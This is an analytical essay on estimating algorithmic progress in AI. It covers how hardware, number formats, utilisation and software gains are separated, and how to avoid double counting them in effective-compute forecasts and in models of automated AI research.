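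The usual estimate is that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, the figure Byrnes took from Epoch AI for the GPT-2 comparison. If that was the divisor, open-model prices must have fallen about 3.9-fold a year. Chip speed is measured separately from price-performance. Epoch AI found that FLOP per second per chip rose 1.41-fold a year in the largest training runs since 2018, but buyers also paid more for the faster chips.

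A hardware trend usually tracks peak throughput in one fixed number format, like the 32-bit trend that Cottier and colleagues used. Dividing by such a trend leaves two kinds of gain in the remainder that do not reduce the FLOP: the use of shorter formats and better utilisation. Suppose shorter formats make inference 1.25 times as cheap each year, and better kernels and scheduling make it 1.2 times as cheap. The 3.9-fold fall in price then divides as follows:

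| Cause | Annual factor | Where the calculation puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per dollar in a fixed format | 1.3× | Hardware |
| Shorter number formats | 1.25× | Algorithms |
| Better utilisation | 1.2× | Algorithms |
| Fewer FLOP | 2.0× | Algorithms |

The calculation gives 3-fold algorithmic progress, but the FLOP fell only 2-fold. The factors of 1.25 and 1.2 are invented, although gains of this size are plausible. At Patel and Nishball's cost estimates, a GB200 offers 1.6 times as much peak BF16 throughput per dollar as an H100, but a company that moves from FP8 on the H100 to FP4 on the GB200 gets 3.1 times as much peak throughput per dollar. A trend that holds the number format fixed would miss this extra factor of 2.

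Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but elsewhere they define it as technical progress other than hardware. Only the second definition fits what they measured. They cite an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that is the total for two years, the gain is about 1.8-fold a year, well below their own rate.

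The match with Ho and colleagues' 3-fold rate for training is also partly a coincidence. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on more text, which may increase the FLOP used in training. Within the price data, rates ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models on the science test to 31-fold for the strongest.

### When date, scale and chips change together

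Ho and colleagues' study avoids these accounting problems but has a statistical one. Newer models tend to be larger, and they run on newer chips, so the regression has to estimate how much of each improvement came from the date and how much from the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that the two are difficult to separate because scale increased over time.

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could severely bias the result. Suppose one developer's methods are four times as efficient as a rival's, so it uses a quarter as much compute to reach the same loss. Because the rival's model used four times as much compute without reaching a lower loss, the regression underestimates how much additional compute reduces loss.

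That mistake inflates the measured rate of algorithmic progress. The regression estimates how much the loss falls each year at a given scale, then converts that fall into the extra scale that would have produced it. Suppose the loss falls 4% a year for a fixed amount of data, D. Matching that fall takes 2.8 times as much data if loss is proportional to D^−0.04, but only 1.12 times as much if the exponent is −0.37.

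Ho and colleagues' fit gives an exponent of about 0.04, while experiments that held the algorithms fixed gave about 0.37. From this, Whitfill makes a first guess that algorithmic progress is overstated ninefold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine would reduce the yearly gain from 3-fold to 1.13-fold and lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years.

Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The form of their equation may also contribute. The experiments separate out the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove, but Ho and colleagues generally leave it out of their fits. If a model has a loss of 2.2, of which 1.9 is irreducible and the remaining 0.3 shrinks with more data at an exponent of 0.37, doubling the data reduces the total loss by only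 3%, an apparent exponent of 0.045. With a total loss of 3.5, more typical of older models, the apparent exponent would be 0.16. Leaving out the irreducible loss could therefore explain part of the gap without biasing the annual rate, because it shrinks the effects of date and scale alike. Ho and colleagues report that including it hardly changed their halving times.

The bias could even have the opposite sign. If the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms, the regression credits their skill to the data and underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better algorithms went with less data, and as 16.5% when they went with more. (Both cases assumed a correlation of 0.5, and the size of the error depends on how much the developers differ.)

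Mertens and colleagues estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Developers with larger models seemed to be less efficient, which is consistent with Whitfill's concern about overstatement, but this result was not statistically significant. After allowing for differences between developers, average progress was still about 3.5-fold a year. This is some evidence against a rate as low as 1.13-fold, at least for recent models. It isn't conclusive, because models from the same developer also differed about 41-fold in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

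In the Epoch AI survey, Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating for his paper. He still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods, company statements and comparisons between individual pairs of models all support this. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since many of the methods use the same kind of historical data and could share the same bias, though the comparisons between pairs of models are more independent.

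### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether known improvements explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2014 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how many more FLOP it needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other publications, they estimated that the remaining known innovations contributed less than another 10-fold. At small scale, they could therefore explain less than 100-fold of the gain.

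The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but combining them achieved only 7.9-fold. In the terms of the four-cell comparison, the interaction was 0.36, so multiplying separately published gains would greatly overstate their joint effect.

The team attributes the missing gains to innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow. The most important is the transformer, the attention-based design of today's language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. To reach a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times fewer FLOP than the LSTM, and to reach a lower one, 29 times fewer. The other is Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. It favours smaller models and more text than an earlier rule did, and the benefit of switching to it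 grows with the size of the run.

The team's figures give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. The switch to the transformer accounts for 352-fold and the new rule for dividing compute for 3.7-fold. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold. An analyst who measures progress from a transformer that already divides compute well, instead of from the LSTM, therefore finds very little of this rapid growth, apart from gains in data and post-training.

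This makes a measure that was supposed to exclude hardware depend on it. A developer with 2012 chips could not have trained the transformer at a scale where it was hundreds of times as efficient. The gain requires both the algorithm and the hardware, so it is another interaction term, but FLOP-based studies attribute all of it to algorithms.

In figures from the same study that Ho quotes in the Epoch AI survey, the transformer's advantage rises from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, or about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute in the largest runs grew about 4.2-fold a year. By a rough calculation, the measured advantage would grow 1.8-fold a year at that pace, even with no new algorithms. Most of the growth in compute came from more chips and longer runs, but chip speed alone rose 1.41-fold a year, which would multiply measured algorithmic progress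 by about 1.15 each year.

However, the slope comes from very small models. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformer experiments at about 10¹⁸, while the conclusions are about training runs of 10²³ FLOP. Extrapolating the 2.6-fold slope to that scale gives an advantage of about 13,000-fold. A 2.1-fold slope would give only about 3,300-fold. Ho's survey gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, six times the 3,360-fold in the paper's text, presumably because the two describe different versions of the analysis.

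Ho objects to the long extrapolation and points out that the study did not test improvements in data or post-training experimentally. He calculates that its results imply a gain of 2.23-fold a year, well below his own estimate of 10-fold. Scale can't explain why models kept improving over the past year, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is a more convincing explanation, and that most of the overall gain may come from data rather than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain would mean a millionfold gain between two models whose designs are not very different.

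Gundlach and colleagues make a good case that the gain depends on scale, but their totals are much less reliable. A small laboratory should not assume that the 3-fold annual saving reported in studies of larger models also applies to small ones.

### How the estimates compare

The last column judges each figure as a measure of the annual fall in FLOP for a given ability.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Utilisation | Number format | Likely bias |
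|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 1.7× | FLOP to match AlexNet | Not needed | Ignored | Slightly high, because AlexNet trained for longer than necessary |
| Ho and colleagues, 3× | FLOP to reach a given loss | Not needed | Ignored | Probably high, especially for small models; size disputed |
| Mertens and colleagues, about 3.5× | FLOP to reach a given score, on average | Not needed if model size and data are known | Ignored | Unclear |
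| MIRI, 16–60× | Lowest training compute for a given score | Assumed for some models | Assumed for some models | High as an average, because it follows record holders |
| Ho in the Epoch AI survey, 10× | A judgement based on several studies | Same weaknesses as those studies | Same weaknesses as those studies | Unclear; high at a fixed scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues (prices), 3× | Price of inference for a given score | Gains counted as algorithmic | Gains from shorter formats counted as algorithmic | High |
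| Gundlach and colleagues (experiments), about 2× | FLOP in small experiments, extrapolated | Not needed | Ignored | Low for data and post-training; uncertain for scale |

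## Using the estimates in forecasts without counting gains twice

Forecasters usually multiply the rate of software progress by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in effective compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with four times as many FLOP as last year, using methods that need half as many FLOP to reach a given ability. Its effective compute has grown eightfold, because last year's methods would have needed eight times last year's FLOP to match the new model.

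The estimated rate of software progress can shift a forecast by years. Ho's example in the Epoch AI survey is Ajeya Cotra's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people in all areas), which had a median date of around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

The multiplication is valid only if no gain sits in both factors. In the letters of the cost formula, with A for algorithmic progress since the base year:

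**effective compute = budget × (P / r) × U × A**

The budget divided by r gives chip-hours, and multiplying by P and U gives the FLOP that the run performs. The unit in which a forecaster measures physical compute therefore determines which gains are still missing:

| Unit of physical compute | Gains still to multiply in |
|---|---|
| Dollars | Hardware price-performance, utilisation, algorithmic progress |
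| Chip-hours | Peak throughput per chip, utilisation, algorithmic progress |
| Chip-hours × peak throughput | Utilisation, algorithmic progress |
| FLOP the model required | Algorithmic progress |

Epoch AI's growth rate for the largest training runs, 4.2-fold a year, is measured in FLOP, so it should be multiplied only by algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues' 3-fold rate from inference prices is a poor match because it also includes gains from shorter number formats and better utilisation. If algorithmic progress accounts for only 2-fold of that rate, as in the previous section's invented breakdown, combined growth is 8.4-fold a year, but multiplying 4.2 by 3 gives 12.6-fold.

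Distillation causes a different problem. A small model that learns from a large one matches the large one's ability with little compute, but this doesn't let the developer train a more capable model on the large model's budget. Ho notes that the definition of effective compute fails in this case. A rate that relies on distilled models is of little use for predicting how capable the next frontier model will be.

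### What Anthropic has meant by a compute multiplier

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined compute multipliers broadly, in a passage quoted in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A multiplier could be a better architecture or a way of running the model more efficiently on the hardware, and Amodei added that new generations of hardware "also have the same effect". In his example, a developer with a 2× multiplier pays $5 million instead of $10 million for the same score on a coding task. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes of about 2× and occasionally of about 10×.

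Amodei then cited a 2020 estimate from his team of 1.68-fold a year, which appears to be Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers. He noted that it excludes efficiency and hardware gains, and guessed that the number was now about 4-fold a year. It isn't clear whether the 4-fold figure includes those gains. If it includes 1.3-fold from hardware price-performance and 1.1-fold from utilisation, about 2.8-fold remains for algorithmic progress, and a forecast should multiply growth in FLOP only by that remainder.

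Byrnes found the claim hard to believe however it is read. He takes it to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, or about 3.1-fold a year, but he estimates that better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer, gave less than 10-fold in total. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing only the current rate, not the whole period. Byrnes accepted the correction to his wording but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020, when easy improvements should have been more plentiful. Byrnes also reads Amodei's wording as excluding gains from better training data, while another commenter had assumed that they obviously counted.

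In November 2026, Anthropic used a narrower definition of effective compute in a video for investors. *Anthropic's IPO roadshow video* (Willison, 2026) transcribes Tom Brown's explanation that total effective compute is physical capacity multiplied by the compute multipliers the company has discovered. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute, a 4× multiplier cuts this to 25, or the developer can use the 100 units to train a model that would previously have needed 400.

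This definition now counts new hardware as physical capacity, which is the right structure for a forecast, but it doesn't specify the unit of capacity. If Anthropic counts chips or gigawatts, capacity still excludes the benefit of FP4, which could reasonably count as a multiplier. If it counts peak FLOP per second in each chip's shortest number format, capacity already includes that benefit. Brown also talks of training "the exact same model" with a quarter of the compute. Taken literally, that describes systems optimisation, since a new architecture would produce a different model of similar ability, but the rest of the passage suggests he meant equal ability.

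Brown says that multipliers "stack" and that each new one has a positive effect on the earlier ones. Small-scale experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the improvements they tested overlapped. Anthropic may have better evidence from larger models, but until it publishes some, multiplying its separate gains risks counting some improvements twice.

Anthropic's offering documents also mention a more than fourfold rise in "compute efficiency" between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026), but the term there means revenue per unit of compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio doesn't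 belong in an effective-compute forecast, because higher prices, more customers or a smaller share of compute used for research would each raise it without making training cheaper.

### Byrnes's two cases of double counting

Byrnes suggests two ways in which a company could arrive at multipliers that are too large. In the first, a developer trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has communication problems, and utilisation drops to 40%. Engineers write better code and bring it back to 60%. Assume that the number of chips doubled:

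| | Chips | Utilisation | Delivered compute (chips at full speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the new code | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

Delivered compute has doubled. A forecaster who multiplies the twofold growth in chips by a 1.5× software gain gets a threefold increase, because the calculation includes the recovery in utilisation but not the earlier loss. Byrnes would count the 1.5× as "more compute". Counting it as software also works if the forecaster also includes the loss, which gives 2 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 2.

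The 1.5× still correctly measures what the engineers achieved, because without their work, twice as many chips would have delivered only a third more compute.

In Byrnes's second case, the developer buys a chip that supports a shorter number format, and its staff adapt the training method and kernels until the format works without much loss of quality. The cost falls 1.3-fold. The company might attribute this 1.3× to algorithmic progress, while an outside analyst attributes it to hardware because the new chips have more peak throughput per dollar. Multiplying the company's figure by the analyst's would count the 1.3× twice. Byrnes would again classify the gain as hardware. As with the NVFP4 recipes, though, the gain depends on both the chip and the code, and the only firm requirement is to count it once.

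Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4-fold rate contains a lot of such double counting, but he has no data from inside Anthropic and says he is still confused. A broad figure like Amodei's can still be correct, because a single number for the fall in cost from all causes counts each cause once. Double counting occurs when someone else multiplies that number by a growth rate for compute that includes some of the same causes.

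### A format counted under both headings

Suppose that in one year hardware price-performance in a fixed format rises 1.3-fold, a new format cuts the cost of training by a further factor of 1.5, and the FLOP needed for a given ability halve. The true gain is 1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 3.9-fold. A chip analyst who uses the new format's peak reports a hardware gain of 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95. A software team that includes the format in its measured savings reports 1.5 × 2 = 3. Each figure is defensible, but multiplying them gives 5.85, which is 1.5 times too high because both include the gain from the new format.

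An error of 1.5× is small by the standards of this field. It becomes large when a forecaster treats 5.85 as an annual rate. The table assumes a constant budget and shows the growth in effective compute:

| Treatment of the format | Annual gain | After four years | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both headings, repeated every year | 5.85× | 1,171× | 3.9 |
| One heading, repeated every year | 3.9× | 231× | 5.1 |
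| Both headings, first year only | 5.85×, then 2.6× | 103× | 6.4 |
| One heading, first year only | 3.9×, then 2.6× | 69× | 6.8 |

Double counting alone makes the four-year gain 1.5 times too large if the forecaster applies the format gain once, and 5.1 times too large if the forecaster repeats it every year. Counting the format gain correctly but repeating it every year gives a 231-fold gain instead of 69-fold, which is about 3.3 times too large. Both errors together make the forecast 17 times too high and put the 1,000-fold gain almost three years too early.

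The format gain cannot recur every year because number formats can only get so short. FP4 can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit. If peak throughput doubles each time, as it usually has, the two halvings would give at most a 4-fold gain, less than the 5.1-fold that four annual gains of 1.5× would require. A chip maker can gain somewhat more by giving one format extra circuits, as NVIDIA did for FP4 on the GB300, but that doesn't continue for long either. Formats will probably stop shrinking well before one bit, since 4-bit training already reduces quality somewhat and requires keeping parts of the model in longer formats.

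### Whether utilisation stays level

Byrnes argues more broadly that engineers have to keep optimising systems just to hold utilisation roughly steady as chips get faster and clusters get larger. An outsider would see a lot of growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, although much of that growth depended on new code.

A commenter on the first version of his post supplied figures that support this:

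| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% (BF16-equivalent) |

The commenter said an AI model wrote most of the comment, with many corrections by hand, so the list needs checking before anyone relies on it. The range for Llama 3.1 does fit the 41% that Meta reported.

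Between the first and last rows, utilisation rose only 1.3-fold, while peak 16-bit throughput per chip rose almost 8-fold and the number of chips rose from one to 32,000. Keeping a cluster of that size as busy as a single chip takes a great deal of software. An analyst who tracks only utilisation and peak throughput would attribute nearly all of the increase in delivered speed to hardware, even where much of it depended on rewritten software, as with attention on the H100.

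Five selected runs can't establish that the trend is flat. Epoch AI's broader estimate of 1.0- to 1.2-fold a year compounds to anything from no change to a threefold gain over six years, so the evidence fits either a roughly level trend or a slowly rising one.

The result also depends on which format's peak is the denominator. The label "BF16-equivalent" suggests that Meta trained Llama 4 in FP8 and that the commenter divided by the BF16 peak. Dividing by the FP8 peak would give a utilisation of about 20%, so an analyst who always uses the peak of the training format would see utilisation fall by half between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Byrnes's claim therefore holds most clearly when the analyst uses the same format's peak for both models, but the calculation must then include the new format's benefit elsewhere.

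### How much room is left below the ceiling

Byrnes also argues that gains from systems optimisation cannot grow exponentially, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and number formats can't use less than one bit. On fixed hardware, he thinks the gains could total about 20-fold if the starting code is careless, and perhaps 3-fold once engineers have fixed the easy problems. Two commenters thought 20-fold was too high. One pointed to the stable utilisation figures and suggested about 2-fold. The other doubted even 10-fold, because FlashAttention speeds up only attention, and the rest of a transformer is mostly large matrix multiplications that already run efficiently.

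The estimates differ partly because they start from different code. The commenter who suggested 2-fold compared large training runs by experienced teams, which never used careless code. Whitfill's estimate for GPT-2 is closer to Byrnes's 20-fold because it starts from much slower code.

A forecast should respect the ceiling on gains from better utilization for a given chip and format, but each new chip makes further gains possible. If an A100 kernel runs at 35% of peak when moved to an H100, engineers can again speed it up by up to 2.9-fold, even if they had nearly reached the A100's peak. The commenter who doubted the 10-fold gain also raised this objection.

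Both positions are consistent when applied to delivered speed, U × P. If U stays between 30% and 60%, changes in U can never raise or lower delivered speed by more than a factor of two, however many years pass. Over a decade, growth in delivered speed therefore has to follow growth in P. If a forecast already uses the trend in peak throughput, re-optimisation adds almost nothing to the long-run rate, even though that trend would be worth much less without re-optimisation. Over one or two years, however, a factor-of-two change in U matters a great deal.

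The ceiling argument also does not cover code that makes a training run possible in the first place. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes in a 16-bit format, 25 times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. A program that cannot divide the model among chips cannot train it, so there is no baseline speed for measuring the gain from dividing it.

Long texts are a similar case. At 131,072 tokens, the attention scores of one head occupy 34 gigabytes, so storing the scores of three heads would take more memory than an 80-gigabyte chip has. FlashAttention avoids storing them. Byrnes puts advances of this kind in a separate category. He notes that beyond a certain text length, the original transformer's memory needs would push utilisation to almost zero. A 2019 variant called multi-query attention reduced those needs but lowered quality somewhat, and later variants recovered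 most of the loss. He thinks the category is very important but doesn't know how to quantify it.

A forecaster can treat such advances as limits on which models a developer can train. Multiplying them into an annual rate would require a ratio that doesn't exist.

### Steps in the trend and a halt in chip progress

In the worked example, effective compute at constant spending grows 3.9-fold in the year of the new format and 2.6-fold in the others. Measuring only the first two years gives an average of 3.2-fold a year, and measuring the next two gives 2.6-fold, even though chips and algorithms improved at the same pace throughout. Actual gains from formats arrive in similar steps, some when a chip ships and others when a training recipe for the format works. A forecast that spreads these gains evenly can be wrong about most individual years even if its average is right.

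A step can also look like acceleration. In November 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, drew attention to a slide from the company's investor presentation. The slide plots a pretraining compute multiplier for code from July 2024 to October 2026 on a logarithmic axis, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Coxon reads the curve as faster than exponential and says that Anthropic could already retrain its Mythos model with a fraction of the original compute.

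The chart's axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Infobae quotes Omar Khattab of MIT, who thinks this leaves the chart without content, and a former Anthropic employee, who calls the footnote standard legal language. Anthropic has not commented, and no one has independently confirmed the slide's origin. Even if the line's shape is accurate, one large step could bend it over a period as short as 27 months. A new format or a round of re-optimisation could have caused such a step only if Anthropic's multiplier includes systems optimisation.

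The split matters most for a forecast in which chips stop improving, so that hardware price-performance stays constant and no new formats arrive. In the worked example, annual growth at constant spending falls from 3.9-fold to the 2-fold that comes from algorithms. Engineers could still raise utilisation to its practical limit, and going from 40% to 60% would give a one-time 1.5-fold gain. A forecaster who had counted the format gain as software would expect 3-fold annual growth to continue and would overestimate the four-year gain by a factor of five.

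Developers could also keep buying more of the same chips. The largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year. Faster chips contributed 1.41-fold, and larger clusters and longer runs contributed the remaining factor of about 3. That 3-fold growth could continue without better chips for as long as budgets and power supplies allowed, though each increase would cost more than if chips were improving.

If total physical compute stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because the advantage of methods such as the transformer grows with scale. An annual rate measured during rapid scaling may therefore be too high for a period without it.

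### Models of automated AI research

The same question arises in models of AI systems doing AI research. If better systems speed up research enough to make still better systems arrive sooner, progress could accelerate without any additional chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Many models of it depend on the returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling cumulative research effort also doubles efficiency. If the returns are above 1, each round of progress adds more research effort than the next round requires, so progress accelerates.

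Tadepalli treats hardware more carefully than a simple extrapolation would, by holding the stock of physical compute fixed in his model. He defines effective compute as that stock multiplied by efficiency, where efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do. In his model, research accelerates only if efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can perform both rise fast enough. His main source for efficiency is Gundlach and colleagues' inference-price estimate, which he combines with three estimates from training.

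The result depends heavily on which gains that efficiency rate includes. In Tadepalli's baseline, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or 2.5-fold, while research labour grows by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. If the efficiency rate included a hardware gain of only 6% a year, removing it would lower the returns to 1. If it included a 1.5-fold format gain every two years, removing that would lower them to 0.83.

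These corrections are illustrative, since only the price-based part of Tadepalli's estimate is likely to contain format gains. But in his simulations, the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the inputs, though he says he is not offering that figure as a probability. It occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

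Better kernels belong in this model because they let a fixed stock of chips run more automated researchers, but the model puts no ceiling on the gains from them. Tadepalli assumes that efficiency keeps responding to research at a constant rate, which is a reasonable simplification for algorithms but not for utilisation. If the measured rate includes systems optimisation, the model would project further gains from it even after the chips are nearly fully used, when those gains would stop. The model also has no separate term for re-optimisation, which would be largely unnecessary if the chips never changed.

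Re-optimisation also affects estimates of research productivity. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers spend the year making old methods work on new chips, and utilisation ends the year unchanged. Dividing the fall in FLOP by all 100 researchers understates how much each of the 60 working on algorithms achieved. If the company then kept the same chips, it could move the other 40 to algorithms and raise its algorithmic research effort by two-thirds, but only once.

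Growth rates are less vulnerable to this than levels. If re-optimisation always takes 40% of the staff, the number of people working on algorithms grows as fast as the total, and Tadepalli's ratio doesn't change. But if that share rose from 20% to 40% over two years, effort on algorithms would have grown by 0.72 a year instead of 0.86, and the ratio would be about 1.3 instead of 1.07. Ignoring the rise would therefore make the estimate too low, whereas counting a format gain as software makes it too high. Without data on how researchers spend their time, an analyst can't tell whether an uncorrected estimate is too high or too low.

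Ho raises a related objection to earlier models. Many assume that software improves 3-fold a year, and he now thinks 10-fold is closer. With the same growth in research effort, the faster rate would roughly double the estimated returns to that effort. But as far as he knows, none of the models accounts for the software progress that comes from larger training runs, so they overestimate how much research effort contributes. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before his survey, though he doesn't rule it out.

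Recent evidence from inside a company doesn't settle the question. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes a METR review based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI assistance caused much of the change. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also warned that the speedup may not extend to messier tasks.

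"Twice as fast" refers to progress on benchmarks, so a forecaster cannot multiply it by physical compute as if it were a gain in efficiency. It is also unclear whether excluding training compute excludes gains from new formats and better utilisation in training. It does if METR counted the FLOP that each run performed, but not if it counted chips. Anthropic redacted a lot of the review, and co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to know by how much.

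### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has also reported how much its models sped up a given piece of training code in a test. A model from May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast, and one from April 2026 made it 52 times as fast. Dividing 52 by 3 suggests a 17-fold improvement in 11 months, far above any plausible estimate of annual software progress.

Both models started from the same code, so the newer model's 52-fold speedup replaces the older model's 3-fold speedup and should not be multiplied by it. The roughly 17-fold ratio between them measures how much better the newer model is at optimising a program, and no training run at Anthropic became 17 times cheaper as a result.

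The size of the speedup also depends on how slow the original code was. If the models left the underlying computation unchanged, a 52-fold gain means the original ran at less than 2% of the speed the hardware allowed. A production run at 40% utilisation can become at most 2.5 times faster on the same chip and in the same format. The test therefore resembles Byrnes's case of careless starting code, where very large gains are possible, but only once. As models approach the limit for this program, the score will level off even if their skill keeps improving.

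The result is more useful as evidence about timing. A model that can do most of the optimisation on an unfamiliar program may also shorten the wait between a new chip's launch and good code for it, as Anthropic claims happened with its AMD port. Measured efficiency would then rise more steeply after each chip launch, but the ceiling on total gains from systems optimisation would stay the same.

### A procedure for combining the estimates

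The following steps keep each gain in one place:

1. **Fix the yardstick.** Choose an ability, a way of testing it and a unit of physical compute, and keep all of them for the whole period. The test can decide the answer. In IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were almost identical, at about 0.904 and 0.902, but on a combined index of capability tests they scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. An analyst who used loss would miss nearly all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3, most of which came after pretraining. (Kaplan was arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit pretraining loss, so he had reason to choose striking examples.)

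2. **State the number format.** Give it next to every peak throughput, utilisation and price-performance figure. If the hardware trend holds the format fixed, the gain from a new format is still missing. If the trend follows each chip's shortest format, the gain is already included, and utilisation has to use the same peak.

3. **Choose one heading for interaction gains.** Put the new format's benefit under hardware or software, or list it separately, and remove it from the other factors. Do the same with utilisation that a larger cluster lost and engineers restored. Then multiply all the factors and compare the product with the measured fall in cost. In the worked example, a product of 5.85 against a measured 3.9 would reveal the mistake immediately. Before projecting the result, separate gains that can continue from those that happen once.

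4. **Give a range over attribution rules.** For the worked example, where the format gain needs both the chip and the recipe, the range is:

| Rule for the format's 1.5× | Hardware | Software | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to hardware | 1.95× | 2.0× | 3.9× |
| Shapley split | 1.6× | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| All to software | 1.3× | 3.0× | 3.9× |

The software gain is then 2- to 3-fold, depending on the choice of rule. Measurement errors widen this range. A forecast that assumes no new chips should use the 2-fold figure, since chips that already have the format cannot gain from it again.
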